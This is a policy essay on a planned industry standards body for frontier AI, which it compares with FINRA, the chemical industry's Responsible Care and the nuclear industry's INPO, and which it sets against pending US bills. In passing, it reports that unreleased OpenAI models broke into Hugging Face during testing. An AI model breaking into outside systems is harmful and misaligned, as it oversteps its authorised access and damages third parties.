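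Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report that, within three days of Hassabis's essay, the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. The plan for federal oversight then stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's summary of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on anonymous sources.

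The companies themselves have confirmed very little of what the press has reported since.

| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI's public statement of 15 September |
| The tentative name, and a launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Anonymous sources in The Information |
| No government oversight | Anonymous sources in The Information |
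| Standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors | Press reports that followed The Information's |
| Powers of enforcement | Not set out |

In late September, the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive. The target period extends into 2027, so the plan isn't late yet, and the founders could still add any of the missing features.

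### What the plan leaves open

Certifying auditors may be the most useful of the three reported functions. The White House accord names nobody to check whether the companies' outside auditors are competent. A joint body could do this by licensing auditors itself or by writing the criteria for someone else to apply. But the auditors' clients would have founded the body that approves them, so an auditor that was too strict could lose work across the whole industry instead of losing one client. Giving outsiders most of the votes on auditors' licences would reduce this risk.

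Standards for testing before release would miss some of the most serious recent failures. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. In July, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

Incident reports might have helped in that case, depending on what counts as an incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the models' test. If companies had had to report suspicious behaviour within three days, outsiders would have heard about it by 30 June, but they would have heard nothing until after the attack if the rule had covered only confirmed harm to another organisation.

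It is also unclear who would join. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, but the reports don't name them as founders of the new body. The founders would also have to define a frontier model. California's SB 53 defines it as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A computing threshold like this is easy to apply but misses equally dangerous models trained with less computing power. A threshold based on abilities would catch those models, but only after someone had tested them.

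The three companies already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes a fund that pays outside researchers to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. The Forum helps companies share research and good practice, but it doesn't license auditors or discipline its members. A body that only published better standards would extend the Forum's work, and outsiders would have little reason to treat it as a constraint.

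### Why rivals might be more careful together

A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The table illustrates this with two companies, each choosing whether to wait a month. The figures are one company's gains and losses, in millions of dollars, compared with both companies waiting.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −300 |
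| Company launches early | +200 | −100 |

Launching early is better for each company whatever the other does, so both launch early, even though each would prefer that both wait. Each loses 100, perhaps because accidents drive customers away.

A joint body could solve this problem with a fine of 300 for launching early. If the rival waits, the company gets 0 for waiting and −100 for launching early. If the rival launches early, the company gets −300 for waiting and −400 for launching early. Waiting is better in both cases. A single company's board can make only its own company wait. The company then loses 300 if the rival launches early, and a board that expects this may be reluctant to use its power.

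The solution fails if companies can leave. Suppose a company that leaves the body loses 50 in reputation. It can then leave and launch early, which avoids the fine of 300 and puts it 150 ahead. A company will leave a voluntary body rather than pay a fine larger than its membership is worth. A rival that never joined makes matters worse. If the rival launches early, a member that waits loses 300, while one that leaves and also launches early loses only 150.

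Real companies can sometimes resist commercial pressure without a joint rule, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Customers can also make leaving the standards body expensive. If governments and large firms bought AI only from members, membership could be worth far more than 50.

Even without fines, a joint body can spread useful knowledge, because an attack that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's. Few people are qualified to test frontier models, and Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract them and pay for the computing power to run large tests (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). One well-equipped team could probably test models better than several small ones, and it could compare companies in a way that no company's own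 board can.

### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who sell securities and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its members pay for it, and they obey it mainly because federal law gives them little choice.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
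|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public | No law requires it |
| Power to fine and expel | Yes | Not set out |
| Supervision by a federal agency | Yes, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | None, according to anonymous sources |
| Funding from industry | Yes | Yes, in Hassabis's proposal |
| Outsiders outnumber industry on the board | Yes | Not set out |

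The planned authority therefore has none of the three features that give FINRA its power. Its clearest resemblance to FINRA is that industry would pay for it.

The three features also depend on one another. A broker generally can't deal with the public after FINRA expels it, so it can't avoid a fine by leaving. If Google left the AI authority, it could still sell Gemini. The SEC in turn keeps FINRA from abusing its position or going easy on its members. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

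Federal supervision may be legally necessary as well as useful. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body put a company out of business without government review. If Congress made membership of an AI standards body compulsory, it would probably have to give a federal agency power to supervise that body.

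Even with its powers, FINRA can miss serious wrongdoing. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage several times without discovering his enormous fraud, which collapsed in 2008, and the SEC missed it too. An AI authority with every power in the table could also miss serious problems if it didn't know where to look.

### What chemical companies did without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Every member had to adopt the codes, but the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

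King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government, for 1987 to 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to make effective without explicit sanctions. A company with a poor record can join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing very little.

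Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied data from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined the programme and companies that didn't. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated that plants in the programme polluted 15.9% more, on average, than comparable plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress.

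This doesn't prove that joining made companies dirtier, because the correction may not have captured every difference between members and non-members. Both studies would also miss any benefit that reached the whole industry, for example if non-members copied the codes. But neither study supports the idea that joining a joint programme makes companies outperform their rivals.

The results for accidents were much better. In a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The difference may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a slow reduction in emissions gets little credit. If so, a joint AI body might do more to prevent dramatic incidents, such as a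 model breaking into another company's systems, than to improve routine testing that nobody outside the company sees.

All of these results describe the programme before the association made third-party certification compulsory in the mid-2000s, so they can't show how well it works with outside audits. They also exist only because the law made plants report their emissions. Otherwise, outsiders would have had to rely on the association's own account of its success. An AI authority that collected and published incident reports could create a similar record, even if it had no power to punish anyone.

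### What the nuclear institute had behind it

The best case for industry self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) takes its title from the risk the operators shared, that another serious accident at any one plant could have ruined them all.

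INPO has several advantages that Responsible Care lacked:

- Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run reactor looks like and are hard to fool.
- It rates each plant, and the companies' chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting. A chief executive with a bad rating has to face peers whose own businesses are at risk.
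- The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, requires membership and takes the ratings into account in its premiums. A bad rating therefore costs money.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, licenses every reactor and can fine an operator or shut its plant down.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much the last of these matters. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not made the necessary changes. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's senior management to its directors, and the chief executive soon left. Managers took INPO's criticism far more seriously after the shutdown.

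American reactors became much more reliable in the decades after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no one can separate the two effects. The record therefore supports having INPO together with a regulator, but it doesn't show that INPO would have worked alone.

AI companies are partly in the same position as the nuclear operators, since a catastrophe at one could bring harsh regulation on all. But most nuclear operators in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching a distant company how to run its plant. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn trade secrets. An AI authority would probably need its own permanent inspectors, who would be more independent but might know less about current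 practice.

INPO also shows that a body can constrain companies without giving the public much evidence that it does. It keeps its plant ratings confidential, which may make operators more willing to admit mistakes. The public can accept this because the regulator inspects plants itself and publishes the results. If an AI authority kept its findings secret and no regulator inspected its members, outsiders would have only the members' word that it was working.

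After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the presidential commission that investigated it recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission warned that the industry's main trade association was a poor choice to set safety standards because it also lobbied for the industry. The association still set up its own safety centre. An AI authority would be easier to trust if its charter barred it from lobbying.

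### Could a joint body make things worse?

A body that needs every founder's consent can require only what the least careful founder will accept. Suppose three companies would accept testing periods of at most 10, 20 and 30 days before a release. A unanimous vote would set the period at 10 days. A majority vote would set it at 20, but then the company that would accept only 10 might leave.

A minimum doesn't stop any company from doing more, but it may give the stricter companies an excuse to do less. If all three had been testing for as long as they thought right, moving to the minimum would cut their average from 20 days to 10. The authority could discourage this by publishing how far each member exceeds the standard. It could also give most of the votes to people from outside the industry, as FINRA does.

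Smaller companies worry about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez wrote of AI guardrails that "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate," according to The Straits Times. Cohere has an interest in saying this because it competes with the founders, but the concern is reasonable. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue and 10% at one with $200 million.

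The founders could address most of this by limiting the rules to the most capable, or "frontier", models, which only rich companies can afford to train, and by basing fees on company size. They might still define "frontier" to suit themselves. Giving smaller developers seats on the standards body would help if the seats came with votes.

Gomez's word also points to a legal problem for the founders. Competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Courts have given stock exchanges and brokers' self-regulators some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. Without similar federal supervision, the AI authority might have to avoid the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis proposed, which a single company's board can't provide.

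The third worry is that lawmakers will see the authority as a reason to wait. Companies can benefit from citing a safety body in a hearing whether or not it constrains anyone. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI in the same week that news of the planned authority came out.

A joint body could also make good laws easier to write. Legislators don't know how long a model needs in testing or what an incident report should contain, and a few years of industry standards would give them a starting point. The AI Security Institute takes roughly this view, hoping that shared best practice could later inform formal standards, though it isn't trying to mandate requirements. Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI needs independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator that the White House controls.

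The authority may delay legislation, depending partly on what its founders tell Congress. Amodei supports an agency that can block releases, which suggests that at least one founder doesn't regard the authority as a substitute for law. If the founders cited the authority as a reason to vote against a bill, that would be strong evidence for the critics' view.

### What the accord and Congress could add

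The White House accord adds promises but no outside enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism for upholding the accord. It is one page long, and Basu notes that it refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. In a friendlier assessment for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) described the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard that still leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

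A voluntary promise can sometimes become legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has punished firms for breaking their own published privacy policies. A company that publicly promised an outside audit and didn't hire an auditor might face a similar case. However, Duball points out that President Trump did not include the FTC when he listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

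Congress could add much more. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would do:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
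- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Any of the three would back a joint standards body with a regulator that can act when criticism from peers fails, as INPO had at Peach Bottom. The MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, because a company would need the government's approval to release a model even if the authority and the company's board had both approved it.

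The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could supply another part of INPO's system. Developers that had to pay for the damage their models caused would probably want insurance, and insurers would want to know which developers were careful. Insurers could charge less to companies that met the authority's standards, so a bad assessment would raise a company's premiums and leaving the authority would raise them more. This would work only if insurers could estimate the risk, which is much harder for frontier models than for reactors.

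None of this is likely to happen soon. President Trump opposes federal legislation, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it. If the authority launches on schedule, it will probably spend at least its first year without a regulator backing it. During that time, outsiders could learn most from whether it publishes a finding against one of its three founders.
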